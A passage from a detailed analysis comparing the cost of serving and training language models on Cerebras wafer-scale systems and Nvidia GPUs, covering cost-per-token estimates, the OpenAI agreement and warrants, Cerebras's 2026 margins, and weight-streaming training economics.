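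The $40 million that pays for 40 CS-3s could instead buy about 870 GPUs in GB200 racks. To match the wafers' 256,000 tokens per second, each GPU would have to produce 293. Shan and colleagues' two points lie on either side of that number. If each 1% increase in speed per user lowers throughput per GPU by a constant percentage, the GPUs drop to 293 tokens per second each when every user receives about 200 tokens per second. In practice that percentage varies with speed, so this is a rough estimate.

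The next table changes one assumption at a time. "Over 260" means the GPUs are still cheaper at the fastest speed on the curve.

| Change | Wafer cost per million tokens | Speed per user above which wafers are cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.24 | about 200 tokens/s |
| Each CS-3 costs $690,000 | $0.85 | about 150 tokens/s |
| Each CS-3 costs $2.5 million | $3.10 | over 260 tokens/s |
| Wafers deliver 500 tokens/s per user | $2.48 | over 260 tokens/s |
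| Wafers are half as busy as the GPUs | $2.48 | over 260 tokens/s |
| Half of the GPUs' tokens are input | $1.24 | about 125 tokens/s |

If wafers and GPUs are idle for the same share of the time, both costs rise by the same factor and the crossing point does not move. It moves a long way for a company that can buy wafers but can only rent GPUs. If the GPUs rent for $9.52 an hour, the wafers would be cheaper above about 50 tokens per second.

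The GPUs on this curve cannot reach 1,000 tokens per second at any price, so there is no GPU cost to compare at that speed. Special software can push GPUs well beyond 260 tokens per second, but when Shan and colleagues ran their tests, it served only one request at a time.

### Counting tokens

The last row of the table reflects a common source of confusion, which is that many InferenceX results count input (prompt) tokens as well as output tokens, and input tokens are much cheaper to process. From InferenceX data for DeepSeek R1, Patel and colleagues estimate that a provider using H200 GPUs pays at most $0.23 per million input tokens and $2.96 per million output tokens at about 35 tokens per second per user. For requests with eight input tokens for every output token, the average is $0.53 per million tokens, so the same service could advertise a cost of either $0.53 or $2.96.

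The wafer estimate counts only output tokens and excludes the work of reading prompts, known as prefill. Wafers are relatively poor at prefill, so an operator with long prompts would need extra wafers or have to send that work to GPUs. Adding the cost of prefill would raise the wafer figure, but removing input tokens from the GPU counts would also raise the GPU figure, so the two corrections partly cancel out.

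### A check against DeepSeek R1

Patel and colleagues also ran DeepSeek R1 on B200s with 4-bit weights and found that a million output tokens cost about $0.56 at 50 tokens per second per user and about $4 at 125. By these figures, the B200 cost equals the wafer estimate of $1.24 at around 70 tokens per second.

A software technique called multi-token prediction (MTP) cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 on GB300s from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, at 150 tokens per second per user. MTP is a form of speculative decoding in which extra parts of the model itself draft the tokens, so it doesn't need a separate small model.

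The saving is so large because getting more than one token from each pass lets the GPUs run a bigger batch. If each pass yields two and a half tokens on average, a user can receive 150 tokens per second from 60 passes per second. The operator can then use the larger batch, with its lower cost per token, that would otherwise give each user 60 tokens per second. The test used eight input tokens for each output token. Even if the $0.11 is an average over input and output tokens, assigning the whole cost to the output gives about $1 per million output tokens, which is less than the wafer estimate.

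DeepSeek R1 is easier to serve than V4 Pro. Its 671 billion weights would fill 8 wafers at 4 bits, compared with 19 for V4 Pro, and the test requests were only about 9,000 tokens long. Wafers would therefore also be cheaper on R1, so the $1.24 estimate is too high for a direct comparison. InferenceX uses random text and turns off the reuse of old KV caches, which makes GPUs look more expensive than they are, but it also ignores idle time, which makes them look cheaper.

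The MeshRT tests provide another check on cost per token. He and colleagues matched each CS-3 with 20 H200s to equalize power, which also comes close to equalizing price. Kundu and colleagues list a server with eight H100s, the H200's predecessor, at $350,000, so 20 H100s would cost about $875,000. Assuming $1 million per CS-3 and with both systems tuned for throughput, the wafers' cost per token would have been between half the GPUs' cost and about the same on three of the four models, and about twice the GPUs' cost on Qwen3.5-35B.

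The MeshRT tests used older GPUs and small models with short prompts, for which the wafer's memory is less of a handicap. Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which followed the H100 and H200, produce 9.7 times as many DeepSeek R1 tokens per dollar at 40 tokens per second per user, and up to 65 times as many at 116. Smaller models may gain less, but even a threefold gain would make the GPUs cheaper than the wafer on all four models tested.

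### Cerebras's claim of 32% lower cost

Cerebras (2025) makes the most direct claim that wafers are cheaper. In September 2025, the company announced that its CS-3 was 21 times as fast as a DGX B200, Nvidia's server with eight B200s, at 32% lower cost. It took the GPU results from SemiAnalysis and tested its own machine on the same task, running Llama 3 70B with 1,024 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens. Cerebras says the cost includes hardware and operating expenses such as energy, but it does not give prices, the number of users or the share of time the machines were busy.

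The factor of 21 compares how long one user waits for a complete answer. Cost depends on how many answers each machine produces in an hour, which that factor doesn't measure. Four CS-3s, the number Cerebras has used for this model, would cost $4 million, eight times the $500,000 that Kundu and colleagues list for a DGX B200. If both systems served one person at a time, the wafers, at 21 times the speed, would produce each token for 62% less.

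That advantage disappears once the GPU server serves a few more people. If batching raises the server's total output by a factor of 2.6 while the wafers still serve one person, the cost per token is equal. A test cited on Cerebras's own page suggests that batching can raise output far more than that. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, running on B200s, slowed from 900 tokens per second with one request to 580 with ten. If each of the ten requests received 580 tokens per second, total output rose more than sixfold.

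The wafers can also batch requests, but they have less memory for KV caches. With Llama 3 70B loaded at 16 bits, four wafers can hold the caches of about 21 such requests, while the GPU server can hold about 830. Checking the 32% figure would require the number of users on each side. The figure could be right at high speeds but wrong when the GPUs are run as cheaply as possible.

Cerebras also notes that its prices per token are lower than those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those companies were selling their own models, so their prices are weak evidence of hardware costs.

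### Nvidia's figure of 12 cents

NVIDIA advertises the opposite result, with a GB300 rack producing a million tokens for $0.12 at 116 tokens per second per user. That figure follows from NVIDIA's inputs of $2.65 per GPU-hour and 6,000 tokens per second per GPU. At the B300's late-November rent of $10.85 an hour, the same GPU would produce a million tokens for about $0.50.

Nvidia credits the result to InferenceX but does not state the mix of input and output tokens. If every token were output, each GPU would serve 52 users at once. If requests had eight input tokens for each output token, each GPU would serve about six users, and the total cost would be $1.10 per million output tokens. The wafer's estimated cost is close to that, at $1.24, and its speed per user is more than eight times as high.

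The 12-cent cost also depends heavily on the configuration. Shan and colleagues' curve shows almost the same throughput, 5,900 tokens per second per GPU, at only 25 tokens per second per user. If a GPU can sustain that throughput at 116 tokens per second per user, wafers are much harder to justify at moderate speeds.

Nvidia compares the GB300 only with its own older H200, which it puts at $4.20 per million tokens. This shows how quickly GPU costs have fallen but does not test wafers. Software has contributed to the fall. Nvidia says the cost of running GPT-OSS-120B on a B200 dropped from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens within two months of launch, on the same hardware. Comparisons with wafers therefore go out of date quickly if they use old GPU results.

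### Two academic comparisons

In March 2025, Kundu and colleagues compared racks of similar size and power and concluded that the B200 offered 1.5 to 3 times as much performance per watt per dollar as the CS-3. They assumed a price of $2.5 million per CS-3, much higher than later estimates, which lowers the CS-3's result. But they also used Cerebras's advertised 125 PFLOPS instead of the dense figure, which raises it. The advertised figure counts skipped operations, which inflate it eightfold. Their B200 figure counts them too, but is inflated only twofold.

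The next table corrects these inputs for 16-bit arithmetic. It compares performance per dollar alone, since the racks use nearly the same power.

| | As published | With dense arithmetic | Dense, with CS-3s at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack with two CS-3s | 250 PFLOPS | 31 PFLOPS | 31 PFLOPS |
| Rack with 24 B200s | 108 PFLOPS | 54 PFLOPS | 54 PFLOPS |
| Price of the CS-3 rack | $5 million | $5 million | $2 million |
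| Price of the B200 rack | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| B200's advantage per dollar | 1.4 times | 5.8 times | 2.3 times |

The B200 is ahead in every column. But peak arithmetic per dollar matters mostly for prefill and training, and fast decode uses only a few percent of either machine's peak arithmetic. Kundu and colleagues did not calculate a cost per token.

A University of California, Riverside review, "Performance, efficiency, and cost analysis of wafer-scale AI accelerators vs. single-chip GPUs" (listed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Review Paper*), is more favorable to wafers. It was published in the journal *Device* in June 2025. The university's summary (Danelski, 2025, *Wafer-scale accelerators could redefine AI*) says the review concludes that wafers can deliver far more computing power with much greater energy efficiency. The summary adds that wafers are costly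 to manufacture and less flexible for small tasks, but it does not give a cost per token.

The efficiency comparison in Danelski's summary also relies on the advertised 125 PFLOPS. The summary lists the H100 at 7.9 trillion operations per second per watt. It lists the WSE-3's thermal power as 10 kilowatts, which works out to 12.5 trillion operations per second per watt. But a WSE-3 in a CS-3 uses about 25 kilowatts, which lowers its figure to 5 trillion, less than the H100's.

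A fairer test compares dense 16-bit arithmetic per watt of complete-system power. A CS-3 performs about 0.68 trillion FLOPs per second per watt and a server with eight H100s about 0.76 trillion, so the two are nearly equal. The summary also repeats Cerebras's statement that its machines use a sixth of the power of equivalent GPU clouds for inference. That could be true at high speeds per user, where GPUs run small batches, but it is not a general measure of efficiency.

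Kundu and colleagues don't settle whether the CS-3 is cost-effective. They attribute its poor performance per dollar to the cost of powering, cooling and packaging a whole wafer, and expect that cost to fall as production volumes grow. A year later, Xie and colleagues estimated that the parts cost less than a fifth of the $2.5 million price that Kundu and colleagues assumed, so Cerebras could charge far less than that and still make a profit on each machine.

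## What customers pay for speed, and what Cerebras earns from it

Wafers can be profitable even if their tokens cost more to produce than a GPU's, as long as customers pay enough extra for the speed. The evidence comes from the prices of fast AI services and the financial accounts of Cerebras, which went public in May 2026.

### What a fast tier sells for

The fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times as much as the standard service and was advertised as 2.5 times as fast, according to Xie and colleagues. The standard service delivered about 40 tokens per second. Fast mode started at more than 100, but by May 2026 it had slowed to about 70, or 1.75 times the standard speed.

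In April, 80% of SemiAnalysis's own AI spending went to fast mode, and its total AI spending peaked at a rate of $10 million a year. If the other 20% went to the standard service, fast mode produced about 40% of the firm's tokens. When Anthropic released the more capable Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many of the firm's engineers kept using the older model. A firm that studies AI hardware is not a typical customer, but this shows that some buyers will pay more and accept a less capable model to get speed.

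What the speed costs Anthropic cannot be worked out from the price. Xie and colleagues believe fast mode has the highest profit margin of the company's products. GPU benchmarks offer a rough test, because faster service earns more per GPU-hour only if the price rises by a larger factor than the GPU's output falls. The table uses two of SemiAnalysis's benchmark results. On the first curve, a tenfold gain in speed cut output 30-fold. In the DeepSeek R1 test, the cost per million tokens rose from $0.56 at 50 tokens per second to $4 at 125. The table assumes that output falls by a constant percentage for each 1% gain in speed.

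| | 2.5 times the speed | 1.75 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | 6 times | 6 times |
| Cost per token, from the tenfold curve | 3.9 times | 2.3 times |
| Cost per token, from DeepSeek R1 | 7.1 times | 3.3 times |
| Revenue per GPU-hour, from the tenfold curve | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Revenue per GPU-hour, from DeepSeek R1 | 0.8 times | 1.8 times |

At the promised speed, fast mode could have earned more or less per GPU-hour than the standard service. At the lower speed, it earned more by both estimates. Anthropic's models and hardware may behave differently, but the slowdown probably made each token cheaper to produce while customers still paid six times the standard price.

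### What the time is worth

Customers compare the price of speed with the value of their time. For example, an engineer whose time costs $100 an hour might wait while a model writes 100,000 tokens.

| Speed | Wait | Value of the time saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens/s | 42 minutes | – |
| 100 tokens/s | 17 minutes | $42 |
| 1,000 tokens/s | 1.7 minutes | $25 |

If someone is waiting for the output, going from 100 to 1,000 tokens per second saves $25 of their time, or $250 per million tokens. That is at least 100 times the $1.24 to $2.48 that a million tokens might cost on wafers in the DeepSeek V4 Pro example, so the savings can justify even an expensive wafer.

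The value shrinks if the engineer does other work in the meantime, and it mostly disappears if an agent runs overnight. Faster generation also doesn't shorten the time an agent spends running tests. Returns diminish as speed increases. In the table, the first 2.5-fold speedup saves 25 minutes, and a further tenfold speedup saves only 15. GPUs can deliver the first speedup, so the premium for wafers has to be justified by the 15 minutes saved by the second.

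Cerebras's customers tend to be companies whose users wait for answers. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) reported new agreements with the AI coding companies Cognition and Lovable. The security company CrowdStrike uses the wafers to check business network traffic as it passes through, so a slow answer would delay the traffic. Cerebras did not publish the prices these customers pay.

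### The OpenAI agreement

OpenAI is by far the largest buyer of the speed that wafer-scale processors offer. Under an agreement from December 2025, it must buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which Cerebras expects to install in stages from 2026 to 2028. Each stage runs for three or four years, and OpenAI can extend it to five. OpenAI also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Cerebras (2026) set out these terms in the prospectus for its share sale.

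OpenAI must pay for the committed capacity even if it does not use it, and it also reimburses Cerebras for certain data center costs. In return, Cerebras must deliver the capacity on schedule.

OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1 billion to expand its factories and data centers. The loan carries 6% interest, which OpenAI waives on whatever Cerebras repays in computing capacity or hardware. Xie and colleagues note that Cerebras may have to repay everything at once if the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI.

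Cerebras also gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers 33.4 million shares at $0.00001 each, so OpenAI could buy them all for about $334. At the offering price of $185, they would be worth $6.2 billion. OpenAI earns the right to them in steps:

| Condition | Shares |
|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan (met in January 2026) | 4.5 million |
| Cerebras's market value passes $40 billion, or OpenAI makes certain payments | 5.6 million |
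| Cerebras reaches agreed delivery dates for capacity | 23.4 million |

OpenAI gets all of the last group only if it buys the full 2 gigawatts. If those shares are spread evenly over the capacity, the first 750 megawatts would bring OpenAI about 18.8 million shares in total, worth $3.5 billion at the offering price. The warrant is in effect a large discount that Cerebras's other shareholders pay for.

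OpenAI's decision to sign shows that it expects to find uses for fast tokens, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's customers already pay enough for them. In May, Xie and colleagues doubted that tokens from Codex-Spark, the small coding model OpenAI then ran on wafers, were worth $10 billion. They expected OpenAI to have to charge a considerable premium to cover the cost of serving models with more than a trillion weights and long contexts. Three months later, OpenAI put the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol on wafers, which gave it a better product to charge for.

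### Why the agreement has three values

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported in January that the agreement was worth more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with the terms, which the companies had not disclosed. Cerebras later put the value at more than $20 billion in its prospectus and first-quarter results. The two figures are consistent because both are minimums.

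The highest figure, $24.6 billion, is Cerebras's backlog at the end of 2025, which is revenue that customers have committed to but the company has not yet recorded (in accounting terms, "remaining performance obligations"). Xie and colleagues attribute essentially all of it to OpenAI. Cerebras counts OpenAI's reimbursements for data center rent, power and security as revenue, which may explain part of the gap between $20 billion and $24.6 billion. Xie and colleagues also assume that Cerebras has already subtracted the warrant's value from the backlog, so OpenAI's cash payments could be higher still.

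By the end of June 2026 the backlog had reached $25.4 billion. None of these figures includes the 1.25 gigawatts that OpenAI has an option to buy.

### Revenue per megawatt

Dividing each value by 750 megawatts and by the length of the terms gives the revenue per megawatt per year. The table also divides the revenue by the number of wafers the agreement would require. The 750 megawatts would power 30,000 CS-3s at 25 kilowatts each, or about 17,000 wafers in CS-4s at about 43.5 kilowatts per wafer.

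| Value of the agreement | Per megawatt per year, 4-year terms | Per megawatt per year, 3-year terms | Total per CS-3 | Total per CS-4 wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $3.3 million | $4.4 million | $330,000 | $580,000 |
| $20 billion | $6.7 million | $8.9 million | $670,000 | $1.16 million |
| $24.6 billion | $8.2 million | $10.9 million | $820,000 | $1.43 million |

If the 750 megawatts include power for cooling, there would be fewer wafers and each would earn more. If the agreement were worth $10 billion, each CS-3 would bring in less than the estimated $450,000 that its parts cost, so that early figure was probably far too low for the whole agreement.

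GPU rental prices give a rough comparison. Kundu and colleagues treated 24 B200s as using about as much power as two CS-3s, or roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU including its share of the server. A megawatt would then run about 500 B200s. Renting them out around the clock would bring in $16 million a year at April's index price of $3.68 an hour per GPU, and $42 million at late November's price of $9.52.

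At $24.6 billion, OpenAI's payments are equivalent to renting B200s for about $1.90 to $2.50 an hour each. OpenAI therefore appears to pay no more per megawatt for wafers than for GPUs, and may pay less. However, the comparison makes wafers look relatively cheaper than they are, because large customers that commit for years usually get lower GPU prices than the index shows. OpenAI also helped finance the expansion and took on the risk that the machines would sit idle.

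The price per token depends on how many tokens each megawatt produces as well as on the price per megawatt. Judging by the MeshRT tests and Nvidia's gains since the H200, current GPUs produce more tokens per megawatt than wafers at ordinary speeds, so OpenAI probably pays more per token on wafers at those speeds.

The agreement does provide a check on the cost estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Forty CS-3s at $820,000 each would cost OpenAI $32.8 million over four years. If they served 256 users without interruption, a million tokens would cost about $1.02 at 1,000 tokens per second per user, or $2.03 at 500. These figures are slightly below the earlier estimates of $1.24 and $2.48, even though OpenAI's payments also cover running the machines. The comparison supports the assumed system price but does not test the assumed throughput, which is the same in both calculations.

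### What the 2026 accounts show

A company's gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells. For Cerebras, those costs include parts, assembly, data centers and the depreciation of machines in its cloud service, but not research or marketing. Cerebras reports its gross margin both under standard US accounting rules (GAAP) and as a "core" figure that it defines itself.

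| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | $193.4 million | $180.1 million | $210.8 million |
| Core revenue | $191.3 million | $209.9 million | $230.9 million |
| GAAP gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Core gross margin | 47% | 41% | at least 34% (estimate) |

The first-quarter figures come from Cerebras (2026). For the third quarter, the GAAP revenue comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), and the core revenue and the 20% margin come from Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026).

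Core figures leave out three things. Accounting rules require a company to deduct from revenue the value of any shares it gives a customer, as it would a discount. Cerebras adds this value back. It also removes the data center costs it passes on to customers, which bring in revenue but almost no profit, and the cost of paying employees in shares. The next table shows how these steps turned the second quarter's 14% into 41%.

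| Q2 2026 | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP | $180.1 million | $25.6 million | 14% |
| After adding back customer warrants | $224.4 million | $69.8 million | 31% |
| After removing pass-through costs | $209.9 million | $69.4 million | 33% |
| After excluding share-based pay and related tax | $209.9 million | $85.2 million | 41% |

Warrants account for most of the difference. They don't affect the cost of making or running a wafer, so adding them back makes sense when estimating that cost. It makes less sense when judging whether customers pay enough, because a customer that receives valuable shares effectively pays less. Share-based pay is a real labor cost, but the share offering pushed an unusually large amount of it into the second quarter. Cerebras's underlying margin that quarter was therefore between 33% and 41%.

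The third-quarter estimate uses the same method. A 20% margin on $210.8 million leaves a gross profit of about $42 million. Adding back $36.4 million of warrants and removing the pass-through items raises the margin to about 34% of core revenue. Excluding share-based pay would raise it further, perhaps close to the 38% to 40% that Cerebras had forecast. Yicai calls the 20% far below the 35.7% that analysts expected, but the analysts may have been forecasting a measure closer to the core margin.

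Cerebras shares rose 17% after its results and news of an agreement with Microsoft (Wheatley, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, 2026). The company forecast fourth-quarter core revenue of $310 million to $330 million (EconoTimes, *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales*, 2026).

In 2025, Cerebras's gross profit of $199 million did not yet cover its operating expenses of $345 million. The company reported a net profit of $238 million only because of a one-time accounting gain of $363 million on a forward contract.

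### A few customers

Most of Cerebras's past revenue came from two organizations in Abu Dhabi. The technology group G42 provided 85% of revenue in 2024 and 24% in 2025, when Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence provided 62%. OpenAI will replace them as the main source of revenue as Cerebras delivers the capacity OpenAI has ordered.

Past prices are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary buyer would pay. G42 also received warrants for 3.5 million shares at one cent each, worth $650 million at the offering price, which is more than Cerebras's 2025 revenue. Customers this large can demand favorable terms, and losing one would leave Cerebras with expensive capacity to fill.

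### Start-up costs or an expensive product

Cerebras warned in its prospectus that its gross margin would soon fall sharply because of the cost of opening cloud capacity quickly, the warrants and the pass-through payments. The accounts are consistent with this. A company that rents buildings and installs machines before customers start paying for them will have low margins for a while, and Cerebras's property and equipment more than doubled in value in the first half of 2026, from $437 million to $987 million. Depreciation was 4.6 times as high as a year earlier, while cloud revenue was 3.3 times as high.

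The strain is clearest in the cloud business, where GAAP gross margin fell from 61% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 as Cerebras expanded its new inference service. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, core cloud revenue rose 60% while core cloud costs rose 98%. If start-up costs are the cause, the margin should recover once the new sites are full.

Growth has helped raise Cerebras's gross margin before. The margin rose from 12% in 2022 to 42% in 2024, as annual revenue grew from $25 million to $290 million. The CS-4 could also raise the margin, since it uses nearly twice the power per wafer and its parts cost about the same. If OpenAI pays by the megawatt and accepts CS-4s, Cerebras could fill the order with little more than half as many wafers.

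The margin on hardware sales is a better test of whether the product itself is expensive, because it does not depend on filling new data centers. It was 43% under GAAP in 2025 and 41% in the first quarter of 2026, and the core margin was 39% in the second quarter, so customers pay more than the machines cost to make. If the estimated $450,000 in parts were the only direct cost, a 41% margin would imply a price of about $760,000 for a CS-3. Assembly, shipping and warranties would raise that price, and the result fits the estimates of up to $1 million better than Kundu and colleagues' $2.5 million.

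But a 41% gross margin on hardware is low for an AI chip company. NVIDIA (2025) reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Nvidia could cut its prices by 55% and still earn the same margin as Cerebras. Part of the gap comes from scale, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $57 billion was almost 300 times Cerebras's in early 2026. Cerebras's custom power and cooling also add costs that may not fall much with volume.

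Cerebras's cloud margin is also less impressive than it looks. A company that rents out GPUs has to pay Nvidia's markup, while Cerebras gets its machines at cost, so its core cloud margin of 42% includes the profit on both the machine and the service. The discount from OpenAI's warrant will continue after the start-up phase, because Cerebras deducts the warrant's value from revenue over the life of the agreement.

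Start-up costs and warrants explain most of the drop in Cerebras's reported margin during 2026, but they don't explain why its hardware margins were already far below Nvidia's. The cloud margin in 2027, when Cerebras plans to more than triple its revenue, will be better evidence of what the wafers cost. If it stays near 40% with the new data centers full, the wafers themselves are probably expensive to build and run.

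## Training models on wafers

Cerebras designed its wafers for training before it began selling them for serving. It presented the WSE-3 at its 2024 launch as purpose-built for training the industry's largest models. By August 2026 it was marketing the CS-4, which uses the same wafer, as an inference machine, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Training gains little from memory bandwidth, the wafer's main strength.

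### Why bandwidth matters less

In decode, each read of the weights produces one token per user, usually at most a few hundred tokens in total. In training, one read can be used for far more tokens. *Jais 2* (2026) describes an Arabic and English model with 70 billion weights that Cerebras, the company Inception and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained on wafers. For most of its training, each step used 960 or 1,920 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 15.7 million tokens for the larger batch.

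If a processor applies each 16-bit weight to just 1,000 tokens, it does 1,000 FLOPs for each byte of weights it reads. A B200 needs only 281 FLOPs per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so its HBM is fast enough. The WSE-3 needs only 0.74, so at 1,000 FLOPs per byte it leaves nearly all of its memory bandwidth unused.

The cost of a training run therefore depends mainly on arithmetic:

training cost = 6 × N × D ÷ (peak FLOPS × utilization) × cost of the hardware per second

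N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and utilization is the share of its peak arithmetic rate that the hardware sustains. Memory bandwidth affects the result only if it is low enough to reduce utilization.

### Weight streaming

Training takes much more memory than serving. Besides the weights, the system has to store a gradient for each weight (how it should change) and the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. *WATOS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for Llama 3.1 405B at about 5,670 GB, which would fill 129 wafers.

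Cerebras keeps all of this outside the wafer, in a memory system called MemoryX. A network called SwarmX connects MemoryX to the wafers. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a study of how to order training text, used this arrangement on a cluster of 64 CS-2s, the model before the CS-3. Each training step works as follows:

1. MemoryX sends out the weights of the first layer, and SwarmX copies them to every wafer.
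2. Each wafer applies the layer to its own share of the batch. It keeps the resulting activations in SRAM and makes room for the next layer's weights.
3. The wafers repeat this for every layer and then compare the model's predictions with the real text.
4. MemoryX sends the layers again in reverse order, and each wafer calculates gradients from its share of the batch.
5. SwarmX adds up the gradients from all the wafers as they come back, so MemoryX receives a single total for each weight.
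6. MemoryX updates the weights, and the next step begins.

Every wafer runs the same program on different text, which is called data parallelism. Training a large model on GPUs is more complicated because the model doesn't fit on one GPU. Engineers usually assign groups of layers to different GPUs, split the large matrices within each layer across GPUs, and give copies of the whole model different parts of the batch. These choices affect one another. Wang and colleagues show, for example, that GPUs holding the first layers of a pipeline need more memory than those holding the last, because they must store activations for more of the batch while waiting for gradients.

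With weight streaming, engineers can also test a model on one machine before running it on a full cluster. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, told The Next Platform in 2024 that a customer could debug a model on a single system while 2,047 others did useful work. According to *Beyond Random Sampling*, the cluster can also change how many machines a job uses while the job is running.

*Jais 2*, which Cerebras employees helped write, reports that 64 CS-2s ran almost 64 times as fast as one. It does not report what fraction of their peak arithmetic speed the machines sustained. Good scaling shows that adding machines wastes little, but each machine could still be slow for its price.

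The simplicity is worth most to organizations with little experience training on large GPU clusters. The largest AI companies have already paid for that expertise, and a small saving on hardware matters more to them when a run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

External memory does not remove the need for many machines either. Kundu and colleagues calculate that training a model with a trillion weights requires the memory of 42 B200s, but only one CS-3 with 8.4 TB of external memory. They do not account for training time, and a single CS-3 would take about 600 years to train such a model on 20 trillion tokens, even at 40% utilization.

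### How much text each wafer needs

Weight streaming relies on the wafer's slow external links. At 150 GB per second, sending the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-weight model takes 0.93 seconds, and each training step requires sending them at least twice. The wafer will sit idle for part of that time unless it has enough arithmetic to do.

In the forward pass, a 16-bit weight takes two bytes to send and two FLOPs to apply to each token. The number of tokens needed to cover the sending time is therefore:

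tokens per wafer = sustained FLOPS ÷ off-wafer bandwidth

At 40% of its dense peak, a CS-3 sustains 6.2 PFLOPS, so it must process about 41,600 tokens each time it receives the weights to avoid waiting for the next transfer. The CS-4 needs the same number because its arithmetic and links are both twice as fast. Decode never processes close to that many tokens at once, so Cerebras keeps the weights on the wafer when it serves models.

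*MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of AI hardware performance, gives nearly the same batch size for a model with 180 billion weights, but only because two errors cancel out. It assumes that weights reach the wafer at 1.2 terabytes per second, but the links carry only 1.2 terabits, an eighth as much. Its results also imply a peak of 125 PFLOPS, eight times the dense figure. The errors do not cancel in its throughput estimate of 139,000 tokens per second, which is eight times too high.

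Jais 2's larger batch gave each of 64 machines about 246,000 tokens, more than enough to keep them busy. The same batch would keep about 380 CS-3s busy. Cerebras says it can connect up to 2,048, but each wafer would then get only 7,680 tokens and spend most of the forward pass waiting for weights. A larger batch would fix this, but beyond a certain size, adding more text to each step improves the model less and less.

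The wafer's small memory is also a constraint. Jais 2 has 68 layers, and each takes 7,168 numbers per token as input. Storing only those inputs at 16 bits takes almost 1 MB per token. If the 44 GB on a WSE-3 held nothing else, it could fit about 45,000 tokens, barely more than the 41,600 needed. A wafer with a larger share of the batch has to process it in several rounds and receive all the weights again for each round.

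### What $1 million of hardware can train

A CS-3 costs roughly $1 million, about as much as two Nvidia servers with eight B200s each. Patel and Singh's dense 16-bit figure for the B200 gives those 16 GPUs a combined peak of 36 PFLOPS, 2.3 times that of a CS-3.

The next table shows the estimated cost of training Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The estimates spread the $1 million over four years and exclude electricity, buildings, networks and external memory. They also assume that a CS-4 wafer costs the same as a CS-3, although Cerebras has not published a price.

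| Hardware and number format | Dense peak | Cost at 40% utilization | Cost at 25% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CS-3, 16-bit | 15.6 PFLOPS | $8.0 million | $12.8 million |
| One CS-4 wafer, 16-bit | 31 PFLOPS | $4.0 million | $6.4 million |
| 16 B200s, 16-bit | 36 PFLOPS | $3.5 million | $5.5 million |
| 16 B200s, 8-bit | 72 PFLOPS | $1.7 million | $2.8 million |

A CS-3 would have to sell for about $430,000 to match the GPUs' cost at equal utilization, slightly less than the estimated cost of its parts. At $1 million, it would need to sustain 92% of its peak performance to match GPUs that sustain 40% of theirs, which is unrealistic for a whole training run.

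The CS-4 costs slightly more than the GPUs for 16-bit training. It would match their cost at 46% utilization, or at about $860,000 per wafer. The Next Web gives the CS-4's dense peak as 25 PFLOPS per wafer instead of 31. If that is correct, the run would cost $5 million at 40% utilization.

GPUs gain a further advantage if the developer can train with 8-bit numbers, which double their peak speed. Patel and Singh describe 8-bit formats as standard on recent training hardware. xpu.pub's *Cerebras WSE-3 Targets the Biggest AI Models with Twice WSE-2’s FP16 Performance* (2024) noted that Cerebras had not announced 8-bit floating-point support for the WSE-3, and Xie and colleagues list no speed gain from it. The $1.7 million in the table is a lower limit, since some parts of training still need more precise numbers. But B200s also have a 4-bit format that is about twice as fast as 8-bit, and any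 progress in training with it would widen their lead.

The wafer in Cerebras's CS-4 has about 14 times as much compute as Nvidia's B300 in dense arithmetic. Cerebras advertises a ratio of 56, which uses sparse figures.

The wafer could do better on a model in which many numbers are exactly zero, because its cores skip multiplications by zero. A CS-3 would have to skip about 57% of the operations to match 16 B200s. Jais 2 uses an activation function called squared ReLU, which turns every negative value into zero. The model's designers chose this function partly because it produces more zeros, but they do not report that it made training faster.

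Electricity adds little to these costs, but GPUs also use less of it. At 40% utilization and full rated power, the run would use about 6.5 gigawatt-hours on CS-3s, 6.1 on CS-4s and 3.5 on B200s with 16-bit numbers. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $520,000, $490,000 and $280,000, respectively.

### Measured performance

There are few independent measurements of training on wafers, and the main ones used the CS-2. In *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) trained models similar to GPT-3 on one CS-2 at the University of Southern California. They used a small sample of the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and projected how long one pass through the whole collection would take. The last two columns below are calculated from their times, assuming six FLOPs per weight per token and 2,048 tokens per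 sample. Zhang and colleagues give the CS-2's peak as 7.5 PFLOPS.

| Model size | Time for one pass | Arithmetic sustained | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million weights | 157 hours | 1.2 PFLOPS | 16% |
| 2.7 billion | 1,258 hours | 1.5 PFLOPS | 21% |
| 6.7 billion | 2,586 hours | 1.9 PFLOPS | 25% |
| 13 billion | 4,943 hours | 1.9 PFLOPS | 25% |
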